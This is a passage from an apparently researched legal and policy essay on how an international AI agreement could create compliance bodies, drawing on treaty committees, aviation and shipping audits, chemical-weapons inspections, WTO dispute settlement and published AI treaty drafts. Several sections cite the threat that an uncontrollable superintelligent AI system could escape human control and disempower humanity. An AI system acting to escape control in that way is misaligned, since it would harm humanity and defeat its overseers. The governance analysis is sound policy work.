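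France and the Soviet Union still refused to pay after losing the legal argument. The Assembly held its 1964 session almost without formal votes, to avoid deciding whether states in arrears had lost their right to vote. A presumption of validity helps a new body start work, but it does little to make an important opponent cooperate.

### Whether a treaty conference has powers of its own

Both opinions are about the United Nations, which has a constitution, a budget and a large permanent staff. Most environmental treaties have only a conference that meets every year or two, some committees and a small secretariat, so it is not obvious that doctrines about organisations apply to them.

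Churchill and Ulfstein (2000), in *Autonomous Institutional Arrangements in Multilateral Environmental Agreements*, made the best-known case that the parties to a treaty can create a body by decision. They found that treaties since the early 1970s had repeatedly set up the same combination of conference, subsidiary bodies and secretariat. These bodies develop the content of the treaty, monitor compliance and deal with outside organisations. They are not traditional international organisations, but they are more than a series of diplomatic meetings. Churchill and Ulfstein called them autonomous because they exist separately from the states that created them.

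If that is right, a conference can have implied powers. Fitzmaurice (2023), in *Statute and Functions of the Conference of the Parties to a Treaty*, a report for an association of international lawyers, explains that states chose conferences over full organisations for "institutional economy". They did not want weaker institutions, so there is little reason to deny a conference the implied powers that an organisation would have. Practice gives this some support. In 1996, for example, the climate convention's secretariat made a headquarters agreement with Germany and the UN, and the conference accepted it, which a mere series of meetings could hardly have done.

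Sceptics see the conference as a recurring diplomatic meeting, not a separate institution with its own powers, and think its decisions have only the authority that the states present give them. Fitzmaurice thinks a conference can be either a diplomatic meeting or an institution, depending on what it is discussing and whether states must confirm the decision afterwards, but she still finds its legal character "unclear and elusive". She also reports that Saudi Arabia protested, arguing that the Kyoto Protocol's compliance system needed an amendment and not just a decision, though she says such protests are very rare.

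Whether the conference is an institution or only a diplomatic meeting seems to make little difference for an advisory committee. An institution can create the committee as one of its organs, and a diplomatic meeting can appoint it as a working group, as diplomats have always been free to do. The two theories lead to different results when the committee claims authority over a government that voted against it. A general power to take decisions does not settle whether a conference can impose new duties on such a government, which is a separate and harder question.

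### What the parties built from different treaty texts

How much the parties need implied powers depends on what the treaty contains. Some treaties give the conference of the parties a general power to create subsidiary bodies. Others have an enabling clause, which instructs the parties to create a compliance procedure later. Some have neither clause, though even these usually make someone responsible for reviewing implementation.

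| Treaty | Type of text | Operative words | What followed | Years after entry into force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basel Convention (hazardous waste) | General power | "such subsidiary bodies as are deemed necessary" | Compliance committee, 2002 | 10.6 |
| CITES (endangered species) | Silent | "whatever recommendations it deems appropriate" | Standing Committee, 1979 | 3.7 |
| Espoo Convention (cross-border environmental impact) | Silent | "any additional action that may be required" | Implementation Committee, 2001 | 3.5 |
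| Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights | Silent | reports go to a UN council "for consideration" | Expert committee, 1985 | 9.4 |
| Rotterdam Convention (trade in hazardous chemicals) | Enabling clause | "as soon as practicable, develop and approve procedures" | Compliance procedure, 2019 | 15.2 |
| UN convention against organised crime | Enabling clause | "shall agree upon mechanisms" | Review mechanism, 2018 | 15.1 |

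The Basel Convention is the simplest case. Its Article 15 allows the conference of the parties to set up any subsidiary body needed to implement the convention, so the conference could create the fifteen-member committee without relying on implied powers. It did so in December 2002 and gave the committee modest powers. According to the text that Fitzmaurice reproduces, the mechanism is meant to help parties comply and must be "non-confrontational" and non-binding. If help fails, the committee can suggest that the conference issue a cautionary statement. Governments had little to fear from the committee, so none had a strong reason to contest its creation.

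The parties to CITES, the 1973 convention on trade in endangered species, went much further with less basis in the treaty text, which does not mention a compliance committee. Under Article XIII, the secretariat can raise a problem with a party, and the conference can then make whatever recommendations it thinks appropriate. The conference set up a Standing Committee by resolution in 1979, and since the 1980s the committee has recommended that parties stop trading with particular countries in some or all of the species the convention covers. In 1992 it recommended this measure against Italy because of weak enforcement. A later resolution reserves the measure for cases where the problem is unresolved and persistent and the country shows no intention of complying.

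The secretariat normally notifies the parties of these recommendations straight away, without waiting for the full conference to confirm them. Fitzmaurice cites the view that the conference has in effect delegated much of its authority to the committee, subject to later review.

A committee that the treaty never mentions can thus prompt a trade embargo, because Article XIV leaves every party free to adopt "stricter domestic measures", including a complete ban on trade in a species. Each importing country could already have stopped the trade by itself. The committee advises them when to do so together, and they remain free to ignore the advice. An AI body might use the same method with advanced chips. If the treaty left each party free to restrict its own exports, a committee could recommend that all of them stop supplying a country that had broken the compute limit. Trade agreements might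 still forbid some of these restrictions, and the committee's advice would not be a defence.

The parties to the Espoo Convention created a body by decision and then tried to give it a firmer legal basis. The convention, which came into force in 1997, requires a government to consult its neighbours before approving projects, such as nuclear plants, that could harm the environment across a border. In February 2001 the parties set up an Implementation Committee, relying on their duty to keep the convention's implementation under continuous review and their power to take additional action.

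In June 2004 the parties adopted an amendment with a new article on reviewing compliance and an express power to create subsidiary bodies. States had to ratify it, and it entered into force only in October 2017, when the committee had already been working for more than sixteen years. In 2008, for instance, the parties endorsed the committee's finding that Ukraine had violated the convention over a canal in the Danube delta. Romania, which brought that case, would have had no committee to bring it to if the parties had insisted on amending the convention first.

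The human rights case is more unusual because the states that created the review committee were not acting as parties to the treaty. In 1966 the UN adopted two human rights covenants. The Covenant on Civil and Political Rights establishes a Human Rights Committee. The Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights does not provide for a committee, and its parties send their reports to the Economic and Social Council, a UN organ whose members include states that have not joined the covenant. The Council first gave the reports to a working group of government representatives, whose reviews many observers thought superficial. In May 1985 it passed a resolution replacing the group with the Committee on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights, a body of eighteen independent experts that first met in 1987.

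The committee now does much the same work as its treaty-based counterpart. It questions governments about their reports, publishes conclusions and issues general comments on what the covenant means. But its power to hear complaints from individuals comes from a treaty, an optional protocol that the UN adopted in 2008, which only about thirty of the more than 170 parties to the covenant have accepted. Because the committee was created by a resolution, another resolution could abolish it. The UN Human Rights Council began a process in 2007 to "rectify" the committee's legal status, but the process produced no change.

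These cases make creation by decision look easier than it is, because the table leaves out treaties whose parties failed to create a body. The Biological Weapons Convention, for example, entered into force in 1975 without a compliance body, and its parties failed to create one in its first half-century, although they held review conferences and, as Fitzmaurice notes, adopted understandings of what its articles mean. A treaty that leaves the conference free to create a body helps only if governments want one.

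### Two audit schemes, one by resolution and one by amendment

Aviation and shipping provide an unusually close comparison. In both industries, a UN agency sets safety standards and national authorities enforce them. Both agencies found in the 1990s that some authorities were enforcing the standards badly, and both eventually began sending international auditors to each country to check whether its regulator could do its job. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) made its audits mandatory by a resolution of its Assembly, whereas the International Maritime Organization (IMO) amended treaties to do so.

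| | Aviation | Shipping |
|---|---|---|
| First voluntary audits | 1996 | 2006 |
| Step that made audits mandatory | Assembly resolution, 1998 | Amendments to several conventions, 2013 and 2014 |
| Mandatory from | January 1999 | January 2016 |
| Time from voluntary to mandatory | About 3 years | About 10 years |
| Source of the state's duty to accept an audit | Its own agreement with ICAO | The amended conventions |

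Part of the explanation is how each agency's law is arranged. The Chicago Convention of 1944 both establishes ICAO and sets out its members' main duties, so every state in the Assembly is also a party to the treaty that the audits cover. The Assembly can deal with any matter within the organisation's field that the convention has not given to the Council, ICAO's smaller governing body. Shipping rules, by contrast, are spread over separate conventions on safety, pollution, training and other subjects, each with its own parties. The IMO's Assembly can recommend rules to its members but cannot add duties to those conventions, so governments had to amend each one to make audits compulsory under all of them.

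Aviation was also unusual because, from 1992, the United States itself assessed foreign aviation authorities and restricted the airlines of countries that failed. That pressure gave governments that disliked American inspections good reason to prefer international ones.

The IMO's delay would have been longer without tacit acceptance, under which a change takes effect unless enough states object by a deadline. Fitzmaurice describes the main conventions on ship safety and pollution as the first IMO conventions to use it. Governments adopted the amendments to both in 2014, and they took effect in January 2016 without a round of ratifications. Most of the decade was spent running the voluntary scheme and agreeing on what the mandatory one should contain, so the choice of legal route does not account for all seven extra years.

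ICAO's resolution was quicker, but the word "mandatory" in it is misleading. The ICAO Assembly described the audits as "regular, mandatory, systematic and harmonized", but urged states to agree to them, "always with the consent of the State to be audited". Each government signed a memorandum with ICAO before the auditors arrived. Legally, the resolution created a programme and an expectation that states would agree to audits, while the auditors' right to enter came from the memorandum. By contrast, a government that refuses an IMO audit violates the ship safety convention.

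In practice the difference was small. By the end of the first round in 2004, ICAO had audited about 180 of its 188 members. A government that refused would have raised doubts about its airlines, and other countries could have acted on them. If an AI agreement created audits by decision, it would probably need a similar incentive, such as making access to chips or foreign markets depend on a good result. A country that makes its own chips and sells mostly at home would have less reason to sign.

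### Delay after an enabling clause

Negotiators who are short of time can compromise on an enabling clause, which says that a compliance procedure will exist and leaves the details to the conference. Nobody can later argue that the conference lacks authority, but those who opposed the procedure during the negotiations can keep opposing it at the conference, where decisions usually need consensus.

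The Rotterdam Convention shows how long this can take. Under the convention, certain hazardous chemicals and pesticides can be exported to a country only with its informed consent. Article 17 requires the conference to approve a procedure for determining non-compliance, and for dealing with the countries responsible, "as soon as practicable". The convention entered into force in February 2004, but the parties did not adopt the procedure until May 2019. Successive conferences considered drafts, and governments kept disagreeing about who could bring a case and what could happen to a party in breach.

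Supporters succeeded then only by giving up on consensus. The conference had never settled whether it could vote on ordinary matters of substance, but the convention allows a three-quarters vote on a new annex once all efforts at consensus have failed. Supporters therefore presented the procedure as an annex and won the vote comfortably. A party that could not accept it had a year to opt out. Article 17 already provided the authority to create the procedure, but supporters had to use the provisions on changing the treaty to get a voting rule.

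The Stockholm Convention on persistent pollutants contains almost the same sentence. It entered into force in May 2004, but its parties did not agree on a procedure until May 2023.

The UN convention against organised crime entered into force in September 2003. Article 32 requires its conference to agree on mechanisms for several purposes, including periodic review of implementation. An attempt to adopt a review mechanism failed in 2012, partly over its cost and the role of non-governmental organisations. The conference adopted the rules for one in October 2018, fifteen years after the convention entered into force, and launched the reviews two years later. The resulting process is mild, since governments review one another, largely in writing, and it is explicitly non-punitive.

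The wording of the clause does not seem to explain the fifteen-year delay, since it required action "as soon as practicable". Even a permissive clause works quickly if governments want the result. Under the UN convention against corruption, the conference creates a review body only "if it deems necessary". Many of the same governments belong to both conventions, and they adopted the corruption review in November 2009, less than four years after that convention entered into force. The Montreal Protocol's parties, who also had an enabling clause, had an interim committee within eighteen months.

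An enabling clause can even make it harder to create a compliance body. The Rotterdam Convention has such a clause, Article 17, but it also gives its conference a general power to create subsidiary bodies, much like the one the Basel parties used in 2002. In theory, the conference could have used that power to set up a modest advisory committee while it argued about the full procedure. But opponents could have objected that the parties had agreed to create a compliance procedure through Article 17 and could not use the general power to bypass it. Negotiators who include an enabling clause in an AI treaty could avoid this problem by stating that the general power remains available until the full procedure is adopted. A deadline for adopting the procedure would help only if missing it had a consequence, such as a simple default procedure taking effect.

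### Framework conventions and the proposals for AI

The Singaporean proposal for a UN framework convention would defer detailed decisions across the whole treaty. A framework convention sets out general aims and duties, and the parties add the details later in protocols. A protocol is a separate treaty, so it needs its own ratifications and normally binds only the states that join it.

In *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach*, Villalobos and Maas identify three kinds of clause that framework conventions usually contain. The first states the objectives. The second sets out broad commitments, which are vague but legally binding from the start. The third creates the organs that keep the process going, normally a conference of the parties and a secretariat. For AI, Villalobos and Maas recommend a hybrid with a wide scope but specific duties and means of implementation on the issues where states already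 agree. Without these, they warn, an AI framework convention could be as ineffective as many earlier ones. One of their examples of a hybrid is the Basel Convention, which regulated waste shipments in detail but left liability for damage to a protocol.

The Basel example also shows the risk, because the liability protocol that the parties adopted in 1999 still had too few ratifications to enter into force a quarter of a century later. The time between a framework convention and a working protocol varies widely. States adopted the ozone convention in 1985 and the Montreal Protocol was in force by January 1989, but the Kyoto Protocol did not enter into force until February 2005, although the climate convention was adopted in 1992.

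Cass-Beggs, Clare and colleagues (2024) propose a more detailed plan for AI in *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges*, a discussion paper from a Canadian think tank. Their convention would establish a conference of the parties and ways to review implementation and promote compliance. They suggest leaving most other institutions to later protocols so that states can reach agreement quickly. The most urgent protocol would deal with threats to public safety, such as AI-assisted weapons and the loss of human control over AI.

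That protocol could create an agency to set standards and monitor implementation, a political council, a scientific commission, a joint laboratory and a way to settle disputes. Cass-Beggs and colleagues sort AI systems into four levels of risk. Governments could regulate systems at the lowest level as they liked. Those at the second would require a licence under common standards, those at the third would be allowed only in the joint laboratory, and nobody could develop systems at the highest level until adequate safeguards existed. Parties would have to cooperate fully with verification, including monitoring of AI facilities.

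Under this plan, states would consent to the intrusive powers in a new treaty, as the cautious view requires. The conference could meanwhile create an advisory committee by decision, which makes the approach more flexible than one long negotiation over everything. But states can join the framework without joining the protocol, as the United States did when it ratified the climate convention but not the Kyoto Protocol. Cass-Beggs and colleagues accept that a core group might start the safety protocol alone, although they want it to apply universally eventually. If the United States or China stayed outside that group, a committee under the framework convention could still ask that government about its general duty to reduce AI risks, but would have no compute limit to hold it to.

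## The case for a body whose decisions bind

The strictest proposals for AI agreements would let an international body give orders to governments. Suppose a company is three weeks from finishing a training run that might produce a system nobody can control, and its government wants the result. The government could ignore advice to stop the run, but a binding order would oblige it to stop the company.

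Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) make the argument most fully in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit, and want governments to halt work towards artificial superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. They fear it could permanently disempower humanity if its goals conflicted with human interests. Under most treaties, a country can correct a breach later. If it uses too much of an ozone-depleting chemical one year, for example, it can use less the next. But Scher and colleagues think a single forbidden AI system could do irreversible harm, and that developers cannot reliably predict how large a training run would produce one. An order to stop would therefore have to come before the run finished.

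Rivalry makes the problem worse. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If China paused too, developers elsewhere would take longer to catch up, perhaps a couple of years. Even under an agreement, each government would suspect the other of hiding chips. On this view, neither will hold back unless inspectors can check the other's data centres and someone can act on what they find.

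An AI body would also have to change its rules quickly. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given capability by a factor of three each year. At that rate, after three years a developer could stay within a fixed compute limit and build a system that would have needed 27 times as much computation at the start. If the parties had to lower the limit through an amendment that took eight years to enter into force, as the Kyoto Protocol's did, the factor would be more than 6,000. The draft would also restrict research on algorithms, which should slow the trend, though Scher and colleagues think some progress may continue.

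The strength of this case depends on how likely and how sudden one expects the harm to be. Scher and colleagues write that many experts put the chance of future AI advances causing human extinction at around 10 per cent, though they acknowledge that experts differ. A government that expects smaller accidents to give warning first can reasonably prefer to start with an advisory body and give it binding powers later. The need for speed does not by itself require an international body, since a national government can act against a company much faster, as the United States did against Anthropic in June. An international order is useful mainly when the company's own government wants the run to go ahead, or when other governments do not trust that country's regulator.

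A binding order changes a government's legal position even if the government defies it. Without an order, other states have to show that a training run exceeded the limit, which may take evidence they cannot get. If the body orders the government to open a data centre to inspection and it refuses, other states can see the breach and respond with countermeasures. The body still needs reliable facts before it issues most orders. The law professors Martin and Kelly (2026) argue in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* that frontier development can be subject to constraints that outsiders can verify and audit.

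### How the published drafts would decide

Scher and colleagues include a complete draft agreement. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, published on the website of Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, shares much of the same wording but has a different voting system. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, recommend a treaty that relies on AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes an International AI Agency whose certificates would determine which countries could import advanced chips.

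| Proposal | Who decides, and how | What a decision obliges | Where it could fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | A council of the United States and China, by consensus | Governments must stop training runs, open suspected sites within 24 hours or give up AI chips | Either country can block an inspection of itself |
| If Anyone Builds It | A council of fifteen states, mostly by majority and without vetoes | Much the same | The United States or China may refuse to join a body that can outvote it |
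| Scholefield and colleagues | A network of national AI safety institutes | Governments should make sure that development of the model pauses | No rule for disagreements between institutes |
| Belfield | An international agency that certifies national regulation | Uncertified countries may not import advanced chips | Little hold over a country that makes its own chips |

Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, nobody may use more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations to train a model, about a quarter of the number used to train DeepSeek-R1, a leading Chinese model of early 2025. Training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations need written approval from an American and a Chinese inspector, both on site. This rule applies to every party, so a French company would need permission from officials of two foreign governments.

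A technical body does the daily work and can order a pause if monitoring finds worrying capabilities. Its Director-General can immediately tighten the limits for 30 days when waiting would pose a security risk. The technical body sits under an Executive Council, which at first has only two members, the United States and China. Either member can veto the technical body's decisions. The draft is unclear about whether a veto can end an emergency limit before the 30 days are up.

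The Council's own decisions require consensus, including decisions to approve challenge inspections (short-notice visits to suspected sites) and to find that a party has violated the agreement. No provision on the Council, inspections or disputes stops a member from voting in its own case. The United States could therefore block an inspection in Texas, and China could block one in Guizhou.

Other parties would have much less protection. The Council could amend the agreement by consensus, and the amendment would take effect without anyone else's acceptance. A party that disliked the change could withdraw, but only by giving twelve months' notice and surrendering or disabling its large chip clusters.

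Scher and colleagues defend this arrangement as reflecting who holds power over AI. They expect the United States and China to check each other through their own intelligence services, and the technical body would have to share everything it learned with both. If China blocked an inspection, the United States could still act alone under Article XII, which permits "Protective Actions" against a state developing superintelligence, from cyber sabotage to military strikes on AI hardware. The Council would review the action afterwards, again by consensus, so the United States could block any criticism of itself. In a dispute between the two leading AI powers, the Council therefore could not bind either country to a decision that country opposed.

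The legal basis for Article XII is also weak. It relies on the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter, which refers to an armed attack, and few governments would accept that a training run is one. A treaty also cannot authorise attacks on states that have not joined it.

The draft agreement from If Anyone Builds It gives decisions about inspections and the compute limit to a council with seats for the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten elected states. Eight votes can approve an inspection of any party, including the United States or China. If members cannot reach consensus within 24 hours on a change to the compute limit, a majority of those present and voting decides. Ten members make a quorum, so six of them could change the limit for every party.

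Changing the treaty's main text is far harder. Under *Article XIV* of If Anyone Builds It, every party must accept an amendment. If the council recommends the amendment, acceptance is tacit, and it passes unless a party rejects it within 90 days. So one small state could block a new voting rule, even though six council members could make the compute limit ten times stricter.

The 90-day rule closely resembles one in the Chemical Weapons Convention. But the convention uses its version for technical and administrative changes, and an objection sends the proposal to the conference, which can still adopt it. The AI draft has no such step. The draft is meant only as an illustration, and If Anyone Builds It warns that its writers are not well versed in international law.

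Both drafts also require the inspected party to approve the inspectors. The international body would help maintain lists of approved inspectors, but neither draft has a rule for what happens if a government approves nobody. That could give any party a way to stop an inspection without a vote.

The drafts differ on what happens when officials do nothing. Under the If Anyone Builds It text, a developer that has reported a run below the limit can go ahead if the agency has not responded within 30 days, although the agency can extend that period. Under the text by Scher and colleagues, the run cannot start until both inspectors have signed. These default rules can matter as much as voting rules, because a body whose members distrust each other will often fail to decide.

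Scholefield and colleagues are less definite about who orders a pause. Their abstract describes a network of institutes "with authority to pause development", but their recommendations have the institutes judge the risk and make governments responsible for the pause. They also do not set a voting rule. The treaty would need to specify whose judgement counted if, for example, the British institute found a model unacceptably dangerous and the American one did not, especially because an institute may get full access only to models developed in its own country.

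The evidence may not be strong enough to settle such a disagreement. Scholefield and colleagues note that current tests cannot certify a model as safe. They also cite Luca Righetti's point that a model can do well on a test of dangerous knowledge without being dangerous, since answering biology questions correctly is not the same as helping an amateur build a weapon. Most doubtful cases would therefore go ahead if the institutes had to prove danger, but would stop if developers had to prove safety, as some of the proposals in the review would require. A treaty that let institutes order a pause without saying who bears the burden of proof would leave much of the outcome unsettled.

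Belfield's proposal relies on trade restrictions instead of orders. His agency would monitor whether each country regulated frontier training properly, and countries without its certificate could not import advanced chips. He argues that chips suit this method because many steps in their production involve only one to three companies, whereas each item that nuclear suppliers control has 6 to 59 manufacturers. The method would give smaller countries a strong reason to comply. It would put less pressure on the United States, whose companies design most of the chips, and the pressure on China would fall as China's own chip industry improved.

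### Challenge inspections under the chemical weapons treaty

Scher and colleagues model their challenge inspections on the Chemical Weapons Convention, but the convention has the opposite voting rule. Its procedure works as follows:

1. A party that suspects another sends a request to the Executive Council and the Director-General, naming the site and the suspected violation.
2. The Council, which has 41 members, can stop the inspection within 12 hours. To do so, three quarters of all its members (31 states) must find the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the convention. Neither the accuser nor the accused takes part in the decision.
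3. Meanwhile the Director-General sends a team. The accused state gets at least 12 hours' notice before the team reaches its border, and must give it access to the site within 108 hours of its arrival.
4. Inside, the accused state can protect secrets unrelated to the treaty. It may cover equipment, remove papers and log off computers, but it must then make every reasonable effort to show in some other way that it is complying.
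5. The Council reviews the inspectors' report and can recommend measures to the conference. If the request was an abuse, it can consider making the accuser pay some of the cost.

Lawyers sometimes call this kind of rule reverse voting, because a step goes ahead unless members vote to stop it. To block a step under this rule, an accused government has 12 hours to find 31 allies. Under the If Anyone Builds It draft, it would need only eight of the fifteen council members to withhold their support, and under the draft by Scher and colleagues, the United States or China could block a step alone.

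The convention also limits when a party can reject inspectors. A party can reject individuals when the organisation circulates its list, but after receiving notice of an inspection it cannot remove anyone on the accepted list from the team. Negotiators of an AI agreement could copy that clause almost word for word.

The rules on access would be harder to copy. The 108-hour limit gives a government four and a half days, which may be too little time to dismantle a chemical plant but is plenty to stop a training run and delete its records. Logging off the computers would hide most of what an AI inspector came to see. The 24-hour deadline in the AI drafts is more realistic, and both drafts require continuous monitoring of large chip clusters, which would leave less to discover in a sudden visit. A secret data centre would still be a problem because it would not have been monitored.

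### Reverse consensus in trade disputes

The World Trade Organization (WTO) uses reverse voting to turn the findings of independent experts into binding rulings. Under the trade system that preceded it, a panel could hear a dispute between two governments, but its report became binding only if all members agreed to adopt it, so the losing government could block it. When the WTO opened in 1995, its members reversed the rule. Their Dispute Settlement Body now adopts a panel report unless every member present agrees not to. Adoption is practically automatic because the winning government would also have to agree to reject the report.

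The same rule applies at each main step of a case. A government that files a complaint gets a panel by the second meeting. Once members have adopted the ruling, the loser must bring its law or policy into line with WTO rules, usually within a period that an arbitrator can set. If it does not, the winner can ask for permission to retaliate, for instance by raising tariffs, and members grant that permission unless they all object. The retaliation cannot exceed the harm, and no one can force the losing government to change its law.

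WTO members kept the old consensus rule for choosing the judges who hear appeals, so any member government can block an appointment. The Appellate Body has seven seats, and three judges hear each case. The United States complained under several presidents that the body took too long and created obligations that governments had never accepted, and from 2017 it blocked all new appointments. By 11 December 2019 the terms of two of the last three judges had ended, leaving too few to hear an appeal. The last judge left in November 2020.

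WTO rules forbid members from adopting a panel report while an appeal is pending, and the WTO's appeals body has no judges. A government that loses a case can therefore appeal and keep the ruling from ever becoming binding. Governments have done this in about thirty cases. If a panel had ruled against the United States on China's 2022 complaint about chip controls, the US government could have blocked the ruling in this way.

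In 2020 the European Union, China and other members agreed to use arbitration for appeals among themselves. In July 2025 arbitrators found largely for the European Union against China in a dispute over patent litigation. Governments can thus rebuild part of a damaged system without the member that damaged it, but the arrangement does not help anyone with a claim against the United States, which has not joined.

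### Referral to the UN Security Council

The IAEA cannot impose sanctions, but it can report a state to the Security Council, which the UN Charter authorizes to make decisions that bind all UN members. The agency's inspectors report a suspected breach to the Director-General, who passes the report to the Board of Governors. The Board decides by majority, and no member has a veto. If it finds non-compliance, it calls on the state to correct the breach and reports the non-compliance to the Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto a response.

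The procedure has worked very differently from case to case. In February 2006 the Board voted by 27 to 3 to report Iran, with Russia and China in favour. The Security Council ordered Iran to suspend uranium enrichment that July and imposed sanctions in December. In June 2011 the Board reported Syria for secretly building a reactor, but Russia and China opposed the decision and the Security Council did nothing. The Board's findings had the same legal status in both cases, and the outcomes differed because of the permanent members' views.

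On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's Board again found Iran in non-compliance, by 19 votes to 3 with 11 abstentions. Russia and China voted against. The Board said that Iran's programme raised questions within the Security Council's competence, but it put off a formal report to the Council. Israel attacked Iran the next day, and the United States bombed three nuclear sites on 22 June. Iran then suspended its cooperation with the IAEA. Governments that thought the danger urgent did not wait for the procedure, and a state could easily do the same if it regarded an AI system as an immediate threat.

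The old UN sanctions returned that September by another route. When the Security Council agreed to lift them in 2015, it also adopted a "snapback" rule. If a participant in the nuclear deal complained of serious non-performance by Iran, the sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. Russia and China could not veto the sanctions' return because it needed no vote. France, Germany and the United Kingdom made the complaint on 28 August, and a resolution to continue the relief received only four votes.

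Russia and China then called the move legally invalid and refused to recognise the restored sanctions. They had agreed in 2015 to the rule that bypassed their veto, but it could not make them cooperate ten years later. An AI agreement could include a similar clause, under which a state that broke the compute limit would lose access to imported chips unless the parties voted to continue supply. That clause would likewise depend on the chip exporters' cooperation.

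### Whether great powers would give up the veto

The United States once proposed a body much like the one in the If Anyone Builds It draft. In June 1946, when it was the only country with nuclear weapons, its representative Bernard Baruch presented a plan for an international authority that would control dangerous nuclear activities everywhere. No state would have been able to veto punishment for its own violation. The Soviet Union insisted on keeping the veto and wanted the United States to give up its bombs first. The plan failed, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949.

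Baruch's plan had other problems, including Soviet distrust of an authority in which the United States and its allies would have had a majority. China and the United States might both have similar doubts about a council of fifteen. The bilateral council that Scher and colleagues propose avoids this problem by giving both countries a veto, which is probably why it has a better chance of acceptance. But the veto also lets the strongest powers escape the binding decisions that the argument from irreversible harm supports.

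American politics is another obstacle. A treaty needs the consent of two thirds of the senators present, or 67 if all of them vote. Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, reports that Democrats won 56 of the 100 seats in November's elections, so at least eleven Republicans would have to support an AI treaty even if every Democrat did. He thinks AI divides Congress less along party lines than many people expect. But President Trump opposes binding rules and could decline to ratify a treaty even after the Senate approved it.

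Scher and colleagues accept that the political will does not exist yet. They expect it to appear once leaders understand the danger, and suggest working on transparency and confidence-building before the full agreement. Some of the researchers Scholefield and colleagues review doubt that governments could negotiate such a treaty soon, and would rather strengthen existing institutions and voluntary standards.

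Great powers sometimes accept procedures they cannot block. The United States accepted the WTO's reverse-consensus rule and, like Russia and China, agreed to challenge inspections for chemical weapons. Both procedures have limited effects, since inspectors establish facts and a trade ruling leads at most to proportionate retaliation. Even so, the 1998 US law implementing the chemical weapons treaty allows the president to refuse an inspection that may threaten national security. The treaty contains no such exception, so a refusal would put the United States in breach.

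This suggests that a binding duty to admit inspectors would be easier to obtain than a binding power to stop a training run. Governments could no longer hide the facts, but they would still decide for themselves whether to stop a run. For those who fear irreversible harm, that would be a serious compromise, since the run might finish while governments argued over the inspectors' report. If the inspectors arrived early enough, the other parties would at least have warning in time to respond.

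### Disabling a body without a veto

A government that cannot veto a body's decisions may still be able to deprive it of staff or money. Both happened to the WTO's Appellate Body. While the United States was blocking appointments, it also objected to the body's spending, and the WTO's 2020 budget limited the fees of Appellate Body members to 100,000 Swiss francs for the year. The United States could take both steps without withdrawing from the WTO or openly rejecting a ruling.

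The draft by Scher and colleagues is vulnerable in the same way. The Executive Council appoints the Director-General for four years and adopts the budget, and both decisions need the agreement of the United States and China. If the two countries could not agree on a successor, the post might stay empty. The technical body proposes changes to the limits through the Director-General, so the emergency power to tighten them would then go unused. The Council's members also provide the whole regular budget, so with two members, losing either contribution would be severe.

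The If Anyone Builds It draft spreads the risk more widely. Two thirds of its council can appoint a Director-General, so one opponent cannot block the choice, but six can. All parties contribute to the budget on a scale based on the UN's, under which the United States and China together pay about 42 per cent. A ceiling on contributions could reduce that share, but the agency would still depend heavily on the two states it most needs to inspect.

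Negotiators could prevent some of this with default rules. The Director-General could stay in office until the council chose a successor, and last year's budget could continue until members agreed on a new one. A ruling under appeal could take effect after a fixed period if no judges were available to hear the case. These clauses would stop a government from disabling the body by withholding its agreement, though a large contributor could still refuse to pay.

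## The case for review without binding force

Governments have little reason to withhold money or judges from a body that can only report and advise. Some supporters value such a body on its merits, not only as a fallback for when governments refuse anything stronger. They argue that help and publicity address the usual causes of non-compliance better than penalties do, and that governments will disclose more to a reviewer who cannot give them orders.

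### Why states fall short of their commitments

The first argument comes from Abram Chayes, a former legal adviser to the US State Department, and Antonia Handler Chayes, a former under secretary of the US Air Force. Their 1993 article *On Compliance* starts from the view that states keep most of their treaty commitments most of the time. A government has usually helped write the treaty and joined because it wanted the result. Once its officials follow the rules routinely, reconsidering them for each decision takes effort. Most officials also feel some obligation to keep a promise.

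Chayes and Chayes thought that states seldom intend to cheat when they fall short of a treaty's requirements. A treaty may be so vague that two governments read it differently in good faith. A government may lack the money, the staff or the control over its own companies to do what it promised. Some treaties also require changes that take years, so a country can miss its targets while making progress toward them. Penalties do little to fix these problems, since a fine doesn't give a ministry the engineers it needs. Chayes and Chayes recommended "managing" compliance through regular reports, technical help, and reviews in which a government has to explain its conduct to the others.

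A compute limit would run into these problems immediately. Governments could disagree about whether the limit covers computation used to generate training data or to adapt an existing model. A regulator with two large data centres to oversee and no staff who have trained a large model could miss a violation. A committee that clarified the counting rules and lent the regulator engineers would probably achieve more than one that could only impose penalties.

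The argument is much weaker for the United States and China. Both have the expertise to watch their own developers, so if either let a company exceed the limit to gain a lead, the violation would be deliberate rather than the result of vague text or a shortage of staff. Chayes and Chayes did not claim that deliberate violations never happen, and they accepted that some treaties need stricter compliance than others. If a single forbidden AI system could do irreversible harm, as Scher and colleagues fear, helping a state comply after a violation would be too late.

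### What governments accept when findings do not bind

The second argument is that governments may agree to a wider inquiry if its findings are not binding. A government that expects a binding judgement will fight over who the judges are, what they may see and how they vote. It has less to lose from a report that it can publicly dispute.

The World Trade Organization has both binding dispute settlement and regular, non-binding reviews of each member's trade policy. For each review, the secretariat and the member's government each write a report, and the other members can ask questions. The reviews cover a country's whole trade policy, while a dispute panel looks only at the measures someone has complained about. The members agreed in the founding texts that no one may use the reviews to enforce obligations. The United States went through reviews in 2018 and 2022, while it was blocking every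 appointment to the Appellate Body.

Governments may accept non-binding reviews because they expect the reviews to change nothing. The Paris Agreement is a better test of whether such reviews work, because its committee can open cases against governments that have failed to meet a legal duty.

### The Paris Agreement's committee

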